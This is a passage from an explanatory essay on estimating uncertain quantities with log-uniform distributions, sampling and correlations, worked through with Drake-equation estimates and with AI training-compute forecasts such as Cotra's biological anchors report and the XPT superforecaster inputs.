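The evidence changes the estimate of the most uncertain factor the most. After the check of 1,000 stars, the median fraction of planets with life falls from 0.64 to 0.09, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls only from 1 million years to 860,000. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the failure to detect other civilisations is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived.

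### A compute requirement worked by hand

The same method can estimate a compute requirement. The following example is an illustration and not a forecast. It supposes that training a transformative system takes

**requirement = processing rate × training experience × overhead**

The processing rate is how many operations per second the system performs as it learns, with a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The middle of that range has some support from Joseph Carlsmith, who judged in a summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain.

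Training experience is how long the system would spend learning if it ran at that rate, from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ seconds, or roughly 3,000 to 30 million years. A 30-year-old human has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. The overhead, from 1 to 1,000, accounts for the possibility that artificial training may be less efficient than the other two factors imply. All three factors are log-uniform and independent.

One draw might have u = 0.30 for the rate, 0.85 for experience and 0.50 for overhead. On the log scale the rate is 13 + 4 × 0.30 = 14.2, experience is 11 + 4 × 0.85 = 14.4, and overhead is 3 × 0.50 = 1.5. They add up to 30.1, so this draw gives a requirement of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

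You can calculate the centre and spread without sampling. Each factor is uniform on the log scale, and a uniform quantity of width w has a variance of w²/12. The midpoints add, and the variances also add because the factors are independent.

| Factor | Log₁₀ of range | Midpoint | Width | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing rate (FLOP/s) | 13 to 17 | 15 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Training experience (seconds) | 11 to 15 | 13 | 4 | 1.33 |
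| Overhead | 0 to 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Requirement (FLOP) | 24 to 35 | 29.5 | | 3.42 |

The median requirement is therefore 10²⁹·⁵, or about 3.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The standard deviation is the square root of 3.42, which is 1.85 orders of magnitude.

The mean of the estimate is the product of the factors' means, each of which is (b − a) / ln(b/a). The rate has a mean of 10¹⁷ / 9.21, or 1.09 × 10¹⁶. Experience has a mean of 1.09 × 10¹⁴, and overhead has a mean of 145. The product is 1.7 × 10³² FLOP, about 540 times the median.

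The logarithm of the mean is 32.23, which is 2.73, or 1.48 standard deviations, above the midpoint. A normal distribution closely approximates the sum of the three uniform quantities and puts the mean at the 93rd percentile; the exact figure is 92.6%. Someone who reported the mean as their best guess would be giving a number they considered about 93% likely to be too high.

The tails also have an exact formula. The chance that the logarithm is within d of its highest possible value, 35, is d³/288 for d up to 3, and the chance that it is within d of its lowest, 24, is the same. (The 288 is 6 × 4 × 4 × 3, from the three widths.) Setting the formula equal to 5% gives d = 2.43, so the 90% interval runs from 10²⁶·⁴ to 10³²·⁶ FLOP, or about 6 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the three lower bounds together and the three upper bounds together would give a range of 11 orders of magnitude. The result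 has only a 10% chance of falling in the extra 5, because all three factors would have to be high together or low together.

The largest known training run of 2026 used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. For 10²⁷, d is 3, so the example gives a 27/288, or 9.4%, chance that the requirement is no higher than that. A forecaster who is confident that the run would have produced transformative AI if that much compute were enough should discard the draws at or below 10²⁷. The median then rises only from 10²⁹·⁵ to 10²⁹·⁷, because those draws are about the bottom tenth of the distribution.

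### How many draws the tails need

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many draws. In the compute example, 1,000 draws give the median to within about 20% and the 95th percentile to within about 30%. With 10,000 draws, the typical errors are about 6% and 8.5%, and with a million, both are below 1%. Even 1,000 draws are enough for a first look, because the errors are small compared with an interval that spans a factor of a million.

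How precisely a run estimates the chance of a rare outcome depends on how many draws land in the tail. If n draws do, the relative error is roughly 1/√n, so an estimate good to 10% needs about 100 of them. The chance that the requirement exceeds 10³⁴ FLOP is 1/288, or 0.35%, so 1,000 draws would produce only three or four such cases, and getting 100 would take about 29,000 draws.

JCGM advises using at least 10,000 / (1 − p) draws for an interval that covers a proportion p of the results, which is 100,000 draws for a 90% interval and 200,000 for a 95% interval. A million draws will often give a 95% interval correct to one or two significant digits, and for a simple equation this takes a few seconds on a personal computer. JCGM also describes how to avoid choosing the number in advance, by running batches of about 10,000 draws, comparing their results, and stopping once the averages across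 batches have settled to the required precision.

JCGM adds that the mean generally settles much faster than the ends of the interval. This is a reasonable rule for laboratory measurements, but forecasters should not rely on it. In the compute example, the top 5% of draws account for about 92% of the mean, so with 10,000 draws the mean has a typical error of 8.5%, the same as the error in the 95th percentile. In the Drake calculation, the same number of draws would give an error in the mean of about 26%. When all the factors are independent, multiplying their exact means is better.

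Some models are too slow to run a million times. Forgan made only 100 runs for each hypothesis, each simulating a whole galaxy. For such models, JCGM suggests taking the mean and standard deviation of 50 or 100 runs and assuming a normal distribution. In a compute forecast, this method works only on the logarithm of the compute requirement. The requirement itself has a standard deviation more than eight times its mean, so a normal distribution fitted to it directly would give nearly even odds that training takes less than zero FLOP.

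## Choosing ranges, shapes and correlations

The compute example multiplied three independent, log-uniform quantities: a processing rate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a training experience of 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ seconds and an overhead of 1 to 1,000. The median requirement was 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP, with a 9.4% chance that 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough. More draws would make those figures more precise but couldn't correct a badly chosen range, the wrong shape or a missing correlation.

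### Where to put the bounds

If the forecaster raises the top of the range for the processing rate tenfold, to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median requirement rises by a factor of about 3 and the mean by a factor of 8. Lowering the bottom of the range tenfold, to 10¹² FLOP/s, divides the median by about 3 but reduces the mean by only a fifth. The mean depends mostly on the upper bound because the top order of magnitude supplies about 90% of the mean of a wide log-uniform distribution.

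The chance of an early arrival depends more on the lower bounds than on the upper ones. Extending the rate's range down to 10¹² raises the chance that 10²⁷ FLOP is enough from 9.4% to 17.5%, while extending it up to 10¹⁸ lowers that chance only to 7.5%. For someone who cares most about whether transformative AI could come soon, the bottom of each range therefore deserves the most attention, even though it hardly affects the mean.

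People tend to set their lower and upper bounds too close together. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants gave two bounds for each quantity, aiming for 90% of the true values to fall between them. On average, only about 30% to 35% did. This share was almost the same for every estimation strategy, and second attempts were no better than first ones. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval that contains a third of the true values would have to be about four times as wide to contain 90%.

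Asking for a different level of confidence may not help. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that when Teigen and Jørgensen asked software developers how long tasks would take, the developers gave equally wide intervals whether they were asked to be 90%, 75% or 50% sure. Asking for narrower ranges doesn't solve the problem either. *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* describes a classic study of interquartile ranges, which should miss the true value half the time but missed it much more often.

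People do much better at judging an interval that someone else has produced. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* proposes that this is because people think of only a handful of possible values. The extremes of a small sample are closer together than those of the full distribution, so the intervals people produce from it are too narrow, but the same sample is reasonably representative when they have to say how many values fall inside given limits.

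So a forecaster could show a colleague the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ and ask how likely it is to contain the true rate. If the colleague says 60%, and a bell curve on the log scale fits reasonably well, the 90% range should run from about 10¹¹ to 10¹⁹. These studies tested people on questions with known answers, or on their own work. Nobody can yet check a guess about the compute requirement, so forecasters get no feedback on how wide their ranges should be. I see little reason to expect them to do better than the participants.

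Wider ranges put more probability in the tails. Doubling the width of all three ranges on the log scale, without moving their midpoints, leaves the median requirement at 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP. But the chance that 10²⁷ FLOP is enough rises from 9.4% to 26%, and the mean rises about 40,000-fold.

### Which shape to use

A log-uniform distribution gives zero probability to anything outside its bounds. Because Bayes' rule only reweights the original probabilities, no later evidence can correct a wrong bound. The lognormal and log-logistic distributions have no such bounds. They look similar, but the log-logistic has heavier tails. The table compares three shapes for the compute requirement, all with the same median and a standard deviation of 1.85 orders of magnitude.

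| Shape | 90% interval (FLOP) | Chance that 10²⁷ is enough | Chance of needing over 10³⁵ | Mean (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of three log-uniform factors | 10²⁶·⁴ to 10³²·⁶ | 9.4% | 0 | 1.7 × 10³² |
| Lognormal | 10²⁶·⁵ to 10³²·⁵ | 8.8% | 0.15% | 2.7 × 10³³ |
| Log-logistic | 10²⁶·⁵ to 10³²·⁵ | 7.9% | 0.45% | Infinite |

The 90% intervals are nearly identical, so for most purposes the choice between these shapes matters far less than the choice of bounds. The means, though, differ by a factor of 16 or more, and the log-logistic has no finite mean. A forecaster who samples from it will still get an average, but that average will keep jumping upward as the number of draws grows.

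Forecasters face the same choice when they put a probability distribution directly on arrival dates. In a forum discussion, *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. "log-normal") to use for AGI*, one contributor called the lognormal a good first guess but thought its tails were too thin at both ends, and suggested alternatives including the log-logistic. The same contributor guessed that a forecast built from hardware, economics and algorithms would score only slightly better than a simple distribution. Another contributor recommended a mixture of lognormals.

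A mixture suits a forecaster who has distinct hypotheses in mind. For example, they might give a 50% chance that scaling up present methods is enough, with a requirement around 10²⁸ FLOP, and a 50% chance that developers need a search that takes far more compute, around 10³³ FLOP. If each hypothesis is lognormal with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the median of the mixture is 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. But there is only a 2% chance that the requirement lies between 10³⁰ and 10³¹ FLOP, because that range is at least two standard deviations from the median of either hypothesis. A single lognormal with the same median as the mixture would peak in that range on a log scale.

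A mixture can also combine different people's forecasts. In an essay, Forethought reproduces 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and suggests that mixing the three would be reasonable. It argues that when well-informed people disagree, someone with a narrow distribution has to assume that their peers almost never see things more clearly than they do. This is a good argument against narrow ranges, but it doesn't show that the three forecasts deserve equal weight, or that the truth is likely to lie within the range of current opinion. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

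### Uniform in what?

If x is log-uniform, so are 1/x, x² and 5x. But the property doesn't survive every calculation.

One exception is subtraction from 1. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a technical step might have a very small chance of success, and expresses this ignorance by making that chance log-uniform between 0.001 and 1. The median chance of success is then about 3%. Making the chance of failure log-uniform over the same range also looks like an expression of ignorance, but it gives a median chance of success of about 97%.

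Adding uncertain quantities can also make a low total unlikely. If the final training run and the preliminary experiments each require between 1 and 1,000 units, log-uniformly and independently, each has a one-in-three chance of requiring less than 10. The chance that their total is less than 10 is under one in nine, because both have to be below 10 and their sum can still exceed it.

Multiplying independent log-uniform factors doesn't give a log-uniform result. In the compute example, the requirement has a 20% chance of falling between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ FLOP, but only a 0.35% chance of falling between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. A forecaster who skipped the factors and made the requirement itself log-uniform over the same range, from 10²⁴ to 10³⁵, would give each order of magnitude a 9.1% chance. The chance that 10²⁷ FLOP is enough would then be 27% instead of 9.4%. Splitting a quantity into more factors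 makes extreme results less likely, which is justified only if the factors can vary independently.

Ordinary uniform distributions have the same weakness. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, point out that if the chance of life on a planet is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability that it is below 10⁻⁵⁰ is only 10⁻⁵⁰. But life could quite conceivably need one long molecule to assemble by accident, which could make it that rare. They also tried a log-uniform distribution with a cutoff at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

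### Tegmark's prior and Lacki's

The lower cutoff of a range can decide the answer. The physicist Max Tegmark argued that we are probably alone in the observable universe because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the chance that intelligent life arises on a given planet. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) restates his argument with a log-uniform prior, a prior being the distribution someone holds before seeing the evidence. The observable universe has roughly 10²¹ suitable planets, so we should expect other intelligent life in it only if the chance per planet is above about 10⁻²¹. Since we don't know the order of magnitude, we have no reason to end the range at 10⁻²¹, and most of the probability lies below it.

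Tegmark's own version used the distance between neighbouring civilisations. As Sandberg and colleagues describe it, only six orders of magnitude separate the radius of our galaxy from the radius of the observable universe, while infinitely many lie beyond. Using the chance per planet instead of distance makes almost no difference here, because the number of planets in a region grows as the cube of its radius, and any power of a log-uniform variable is also log-uniform.

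Lacki objects that Tegmark leaves the lower bound undefined. Fundamental physics limits the number of possible configurations of the observable universe, which suggests a lower bound of about 10 to the power −10¹²². But someone who used that bound could practically never be persuaded that aliens exist, because they would always find it more likely that the evidence was fraudulent or that they were hallucinating.

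Lacki therefore spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm. If intelligent life requires N independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met, the chance per planet is 2⁻ᴺ, which is about one in a thousand for N = 10 and about 10⁻³⁰ for N = 100. The logarithm of this chance is proportional to N, and it makes sense to give N a log-uniform distribution if nobody knows its order of magnitude. The table shows the probability under each prior that the chance per planet exceeds 10⁻²¹.

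| Lowest chance per planet allowed | Log-uniform prior | Log-log prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21% | 72% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2.1% | 50% |
| 10 to the power −10¹²² | Below 10⁻¹²⁰ | 1.4% |

Lacki's preferred lower bound, based on the number of possible genome sequences, gives an 18% chance that aliens exist within the observable universe. Other assumptions give between 1.4% and 47%. The choice of bound still affects the result, but someone using the log-log prior could change their mind if astronomers found evidence of aliens.

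Forecasters of compute have an easier task because existing training runs provide a lower bound and the evolution of the human brain suggests a rough upper bound. Lacki's reasoning is relevant when a forecaster is unsure how many separate obstacles remain. If each obstacle multiplies the requirement by ten and there could be 1 to 10 of them, the forecaster is uncertain about the exponent. A log-uniform distribution over the number of obstacles then makes small requirements more likely than a log-uniform distribution over the requirement itself would.

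### Twelve orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed about this kind of distribution. Cotra's median for the compute requirement, with 2020 algorithms, was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), where an OOM is an order of magnitude, Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. Projects that used 10²³ FLOP in reality, such as the language model GPT-3, would then have used 10³⁵. He asked how likely it is that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020 in that scenario.

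The post sketches five things that developers could have built:

- a game-playing system the size of a human brain, trained on thousands of games and then on the internet
- a vastly larger language model, with many copies organised into bureaucracies that break up tasks and check each other's work
- a simulation of evolution, which would have to be a million times more efficient than the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimated for the original
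- automated engineering, in which a program tests and improves designs in detailed simulations
- a search through billions of simulated brains, each running for a year

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that at least something of this kind would be transformative, and said the figure would be 99% without an allowance for modesty. Raising Cotra's 50% even to 80% would bring the median arrival date forward from around 2050 to around 2040.

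Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, challenged the idea of simulated brains. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so Shah estimated that the same kind of search would cost about $3 for a worm, yet he knew of no convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah answered that a search a hundred times harder would still cost only $300. He also doubted that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough for engineers to match what evolution produced, since they rarely beat evolution at design. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the post describes how developers would train these systems but leaves readers to work out what the systems could do.

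Even if 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough, developers won't have that much any time soon, so the argument affects near-term forecasts only if it also makes much smaller requirements more likely. Kokotajlo assumes that it does. The calculation takes the probability removed from above 10³⁵ FLOP and spreads it over lower values in proportion to the probability already assigned to each value.

For example, if the requirement is log-uniform from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, each of the 17 orders of magnitude has a 5.9% chance. The chance that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough is then 65%. Raising that 65% to 90% by Kokotajlo's method gives each order of magnitude below 10³⁵ an 8.2% chance and each one above it a 1.7% chance. The chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough rises from 35% to 49%, although none of the five designs would run on that amount.

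Whether this is reasonable depends on why the forecaster thought a low requirement was possible. Suppose they gave a 30% chance to a new idea that would greatly reduce the compute needed for transformative AI, a 40% chance to present methods working by 10³⁵, and a 30% chance to a requirement above 10³⁵. After seeing the five designs, they conclude that present methods will work by 10³⁵. If they redistribute the last 30% in proportion, the chance of the new idea rises to 43%. But they have learned nothing about new ideas, so that chance should stay at 30%, and all of the freed probability should go to present methods.

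Kokotajlo replied to readers who raised this point that a distribution with little probability on the first six orders of magnitude and 80% within twelve has to be suspiciously steep. Such a forecaster must consider 11 extra orders of magnitude far more likely than 13, and it's hard to see how anyone could know that. The post itself notes that proportional redistribution creates a sudden drop at 10³⁵, and that smoothing it would move more probability toward low requirements. Smoothness is a sensible default for someone with no particular hypotheses, but it's a weaker argument against someone who has specific methods in mind, because each method requires its own amount of compute. Simulating evolution, for instance, might take 10⁴⁰ or 10⁴² FLOP, but the possibility that it works is no reason to give 6% probability to a requirement between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

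### What the absence of transformative AI rules out

A training run of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP has not produced transformative AI. This is the one piece of evidence forecasters have about the compute requirement that doesn't depend on thought experiments. To account for this, a forecaster can delete the compute example's draws at or below 10²⁷ FLOP, which removes 9.4% of the probability, and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.906 so they sum to 100%.

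| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP is enough | 9.4% | 0 |
| Requirement between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| 10²⁹ FLOP is enough | 40% | 34% |

The evidence makes success at the next order of magnitude more likely and success by 10²⁹ less likely. Ruling out the lowest 9.4 percentage points of the distribution makes each remaining outcome about a tenth more likely, but the total probability up to 10²⁹ falls because it loses more from the removal than it gains from the rescaling.

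The first of these effects depends on the distribution's shape. With a single log-uniform distribution, the chance of success at the next order of magnitude rises after every failure and reaches 100% just below the upper bound, even if that bound was arbitrary. With the earlier mixture of two hypotheses, this chance falls. If 10²⁸ FLOP isn't enough, there is a 23% chance that 10²⁹ will be. If 10²⁹ isn't enough, the chance that 10³⁰ will be is only 12%, because the forecaster now assigns 14% to the hypothesis that present methods suffice.

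Deleting the draws assumes that the compute was well used. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP could fail because the developer chose the wrong data or training method, even if a better run of the same size would have succeeded. The model might also be capable enough already but not yet have had its effects, which is a real possibility when the largest run finished only months ago. Sandberg and colleagues face a similar problem with searches for aliens, which can miss a civilisation that exists, so they include a probability that a search would find nothing either way. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that 10²⁷ FLOP would have left no visible trace so far even if it were enough, the draws at or below 10²⁷ keep half their weight. The chance that 10²⁹ is enough then falls from 40% to 37%, compared with 34% if those draws are deleted.

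The size of the run is uncertain too. If it really used 10²⁶ FLOP, the observation removes only 2.8% of the probability.

A much larger error can come from mixing up base years. The calculation above treats the requirement as the amount needed with today's algorithms. If the forecaster stated it for 2020 algorithms, it should be compared with the run's effective compute. At the rate of progress Cotra assumed, that is about 10²⁷·⁷ FLOP, and the observation removes 17% of the example's probability. At Epoch AI's central estimate of tenfold a year, it would be 10³³ FLOP, and the observation would remove 97%. Faster algorithmic progress brings the crossing date closer, but also means developers have already tried more of the range without success.

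### Inputs that move together

If the three factors in the compute example are correlated, the variance of the requirement's logarithm is

**Var(total) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2(ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃)**

Here each σ is the standard deviation of one factor's logarithm, and each ρ is the correlation between two of the logarithms, from −1 to 1. The standard deviations are 1.15 for both the rate and experience, and 0.87 for overhead. A correlation of 0.5 between each pair raises the variance from 3.42 to 6.75, and the standard deviation from 1.85 to 2.60 orders of magnitude.

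The correlations could be positive or negative. If estimates based on the human brain understate the computation AI needs, the processing rate, the training experience and the overhead might all be higher than expected. But Kokotajlo notes that larger models seem to need less data to reach the same performance, so a high processing rate could go with a short training experience. A correlation of −0.5 between those two factors alone would reduce the standard deviation to 1.44.

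A simple way to make the three factors positively correlated is to use the same random number u for all of them in some of the draws. If half the draws use one u for all three factors and the other half use a separate u for each, the correlation between each pair is exactly 0.5. The median stays at 10²⁹·⁵, but the 90% interval grows from about 6 orders of magnitude to about 9, and the chance that 10²⁷ FLOP is enough rises from 9.4% to 18%.

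Correlation can also reverse what a piece of evidence means. Verendel and Häggström studied an argument by Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom that finding life on another planet would be bad news for humanity. We see no other civilisations, so something must prevent planets from producing ones visible across the universe. If life turns out to be common, the obstacle is more likely to come after life begins, and may still lie ahead of us.

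The model gives each planet a chance r of developing simple life, a chance s of going from there to a civilisation like ours, and a chance q of then becoming visible everywhere. If r, s and q are independent, with either uniform or log-uniform priors, discovering simple life lowers the expected value of q, as Hanson and Bostrom argued. If all three instead share a single value with a log-uniform prior, the same discovery raises the expected value of q.

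With 10²² planets and no visible civilisations, the shared value can't be much above one in 20 million, but it could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Finding life makes the tiny values very unlikely, which raises q along with r. On a rough calculation, the expected value of q increases about a hundredfold. Verendel and Häggström consider perfect correlation too extreme, but their appendix shows that the reversal still occurs when a small part of the prior treats the factors as independent. A positive correlation isn't far-fetched, because some universes may produce complexity more readily than others. Sandberg and colleagues tested two specific sources of correlation in the Drake equation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest effects.

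Forecasters often have no idea what the correlations are. Probability bounds analysis finds the highest and lowest answers that any form of dependence could produce. In the compute example, high values of one factor could in principle always cancel low values of the others. The requirement would then always be 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP, and the chance that 10²⁷ FLOP is enough would be zero.

Suppose 10²⁷ is enough in a fraction p of cases. The requirement is at least 10²⁴, so in those cases the three factors together are no more than 3 orders of magnitude above their minimum values. Their average is lowest if those cases use the bottom fraction p of each range. Since the ranges have a total width of 11 orders of magnitude, that average is 5.5p above the minimum. It can't exceed 3, so p is at most 55%. The factors can be correlated in a way that reaches this limit.

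The three ranges alone therefore allow any answer from 0 to 55%. Perfect positive correlation gives 27%, so it isn't the worst case for this question, even though it gives the highest possible mean. Limits this wide are seldom useful as a forecast, but they show how much the original 9.4% depended on assuming independence. A forecaster who believes that the factors tend to rise together, but can't say how strongly, could report both 9.4% and 27%.

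## Turning a compute requirement into a date: the biological anchors report

The biological anchors report, which Cotra circulated as a draft in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the real compute requirement and turn it into a date. Cotra gave the requirement a very wide distribution but used single values for almost every other input to the date. Enough time has passed to compare some of those values with what happened.

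### Six ways to count

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained such a model, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation went into producing it. There is no single right way to count this computation, so she used six different ways, which she called anchors.

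Two of the anchors count computation directly. The lifetime anchor uses the computation one brain performs while a child grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra centred the anchor a thousand times higher because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor counts the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, for a total of roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP.

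The other four anchors start from the size of the model:

**training FLOP = F × H × N**

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. N is the number of these stretches of experience that training requires, which grows with the number of parameters.

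Three of these are neural network anchors, which differ only in the horizon. The medium one has a log-uniform horizon between about 17 minutes and 1.7 weeks, with a median of 8.8 hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds. This anchor's median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP implies about 10¹⁴ stretches of experience. The genome anchor uses the same F, but its assumed parameter count is the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million, and its horizon is 1 to 32 years.

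| Anchor | Horizon | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | | | 10% |

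The lifetime anchor's median is 10²⁸ instead of 10²⁷ because Cotra removed most of the probability from amounts of compute that companies could already afford. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but barely affected the others.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while a model that has to learn new professions may need feedback on how months of effort turned out. Most useful work mixes the two, and small changes in the mixture can greatly change the average horizon. In one of her examples, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills with a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if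 q is 0.2.

Cotra set the weights by judgement. She regarded the long-horizon network as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that it, or something requiring less compute, would work, though she could see how someone might say one third. She gave a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, and thought 25% would also be defensible. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if that anchor is too low, so her date curve cannot exceed 90%.

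The resulting mixture gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022).

### One available amount per year

To get a date, Cotra forecast three other quantities.

- **Hardware.** The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and after that grows with GDP, at 3% a year.
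- **Algorithms.** The requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a ceiling. The ceiling is two orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor and five for evolution, because a hypothesis on which training is already cheap leaves less room for improvement.

Each of these has a single value for each year. Multiplying spending by compute per dollar gives the amount of compute available that year, and the probability for that year is the share of the requirement distribution below that amount. The spread in the final dates therefore comes entirely from the spread in the requirement.

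The median of the medium-horizon anchor, for example, is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In Cotra's spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2040 computation is 64 times cheaper and spending is about 180 times higher, so 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP is available. Algorithms have improved about a thousandfold since 2020, which lowers the requirement to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, still almost seven times the amount available. Algorithmic progress then reaches its ceiling, and spending does so about two years later. Available computation meets the requirement around 2044.

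Repeating this for the whole mixture gives an 8% chance that the compute is affordable by 2030, a little under 50% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The figure of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025 was close to the actual value, as Grok 4, the largest known run as of September that year, used about 5 × 10²⁶. This was partly luck, because the report had assumed too little compute per dollar and too much spending, and the two errors nearly cancelled. In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of compute per dollar in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, because newer chips were better, large companies paid less than she had assumed, and developers used a larger share of each chip's speed. At that price, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $130 million.

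### Caveats and early objections

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that accompanied the release, Cotra (2020) warned that the numbers were still changing and that many inputs were rough. She considered the hardware forecast the part most likely to contain a mistake that an expert could point out, and trusted it only to about 2040. She had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She also thought the model gave too much probability to early dates, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and too little to late ones, because researchers would by then have found other routes to transformative AI.

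Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast, along with a spreadsheet where readers could enter their own values. The conservative version has a median late in the century, and the aggressive one around 2040. This is a sort of sensitivity analysis, but it produces separate forecasts without indicating how probable each one is.

Barnett's main objection was that the report uses point estimates for price, algorithms and spending, so the final curve leaves out the uncertainty about them. He also thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic. Prices had halved only about every 3.5 years in the preceding decade, and he gave an 80% chance that the projected milestones would come late. He argued that correcting both problems would make the forecast later and much wider. He had previously expected AI in very roughly 10 to 100 years, and he saw little reason in the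 report to narrow that range.

A commenter on Barnett's post replied that his first point should make people take early dates *more* seriously, because extra uncertainty about growth raises the chance of transformative AI by 2030 as well as the chance of a very long wait. The commenter is right, provided the added uncertainty covers faster growth as well as slower. Barnett's second point shifts the centre of the distribution instead of widening it, and the shift turned out to be in the wrong direction.

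Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar criticism in 2022. He considered the model overconfident because it uses fixed values for the price halving time and algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions that change over time. He also had two more years of data than Cotra, and guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

### The tournament's inputs

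In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) into Cotra's spreadsheet, keeping Cotra's requirement distribution and replacing the other inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered questions about possible catastrophes. Three of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and just over 30 superforecasters answered each of them.

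| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Hadshar used the 2.5 years for spending for the whole period after 2025. The questions don't match Cotra's inputs exactly. For example, the superforecasters estimated retail chip prices and progress on one image-recognition benchmark. Still, the effect on the output is large.

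| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Most of the 40-year difference comes from slower growth in spending and, to a lesser extent, slower falls in price. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with about 35% from Cotra's model with their inputs. The survey used a different threshold, though, a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 15%.

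By 2023, the most expensive training run had already cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024, and computation was already cheaper than any price in their 90% interval. Their forecast of algorithmic progress was more accurate than Cotra's, but still too slow.

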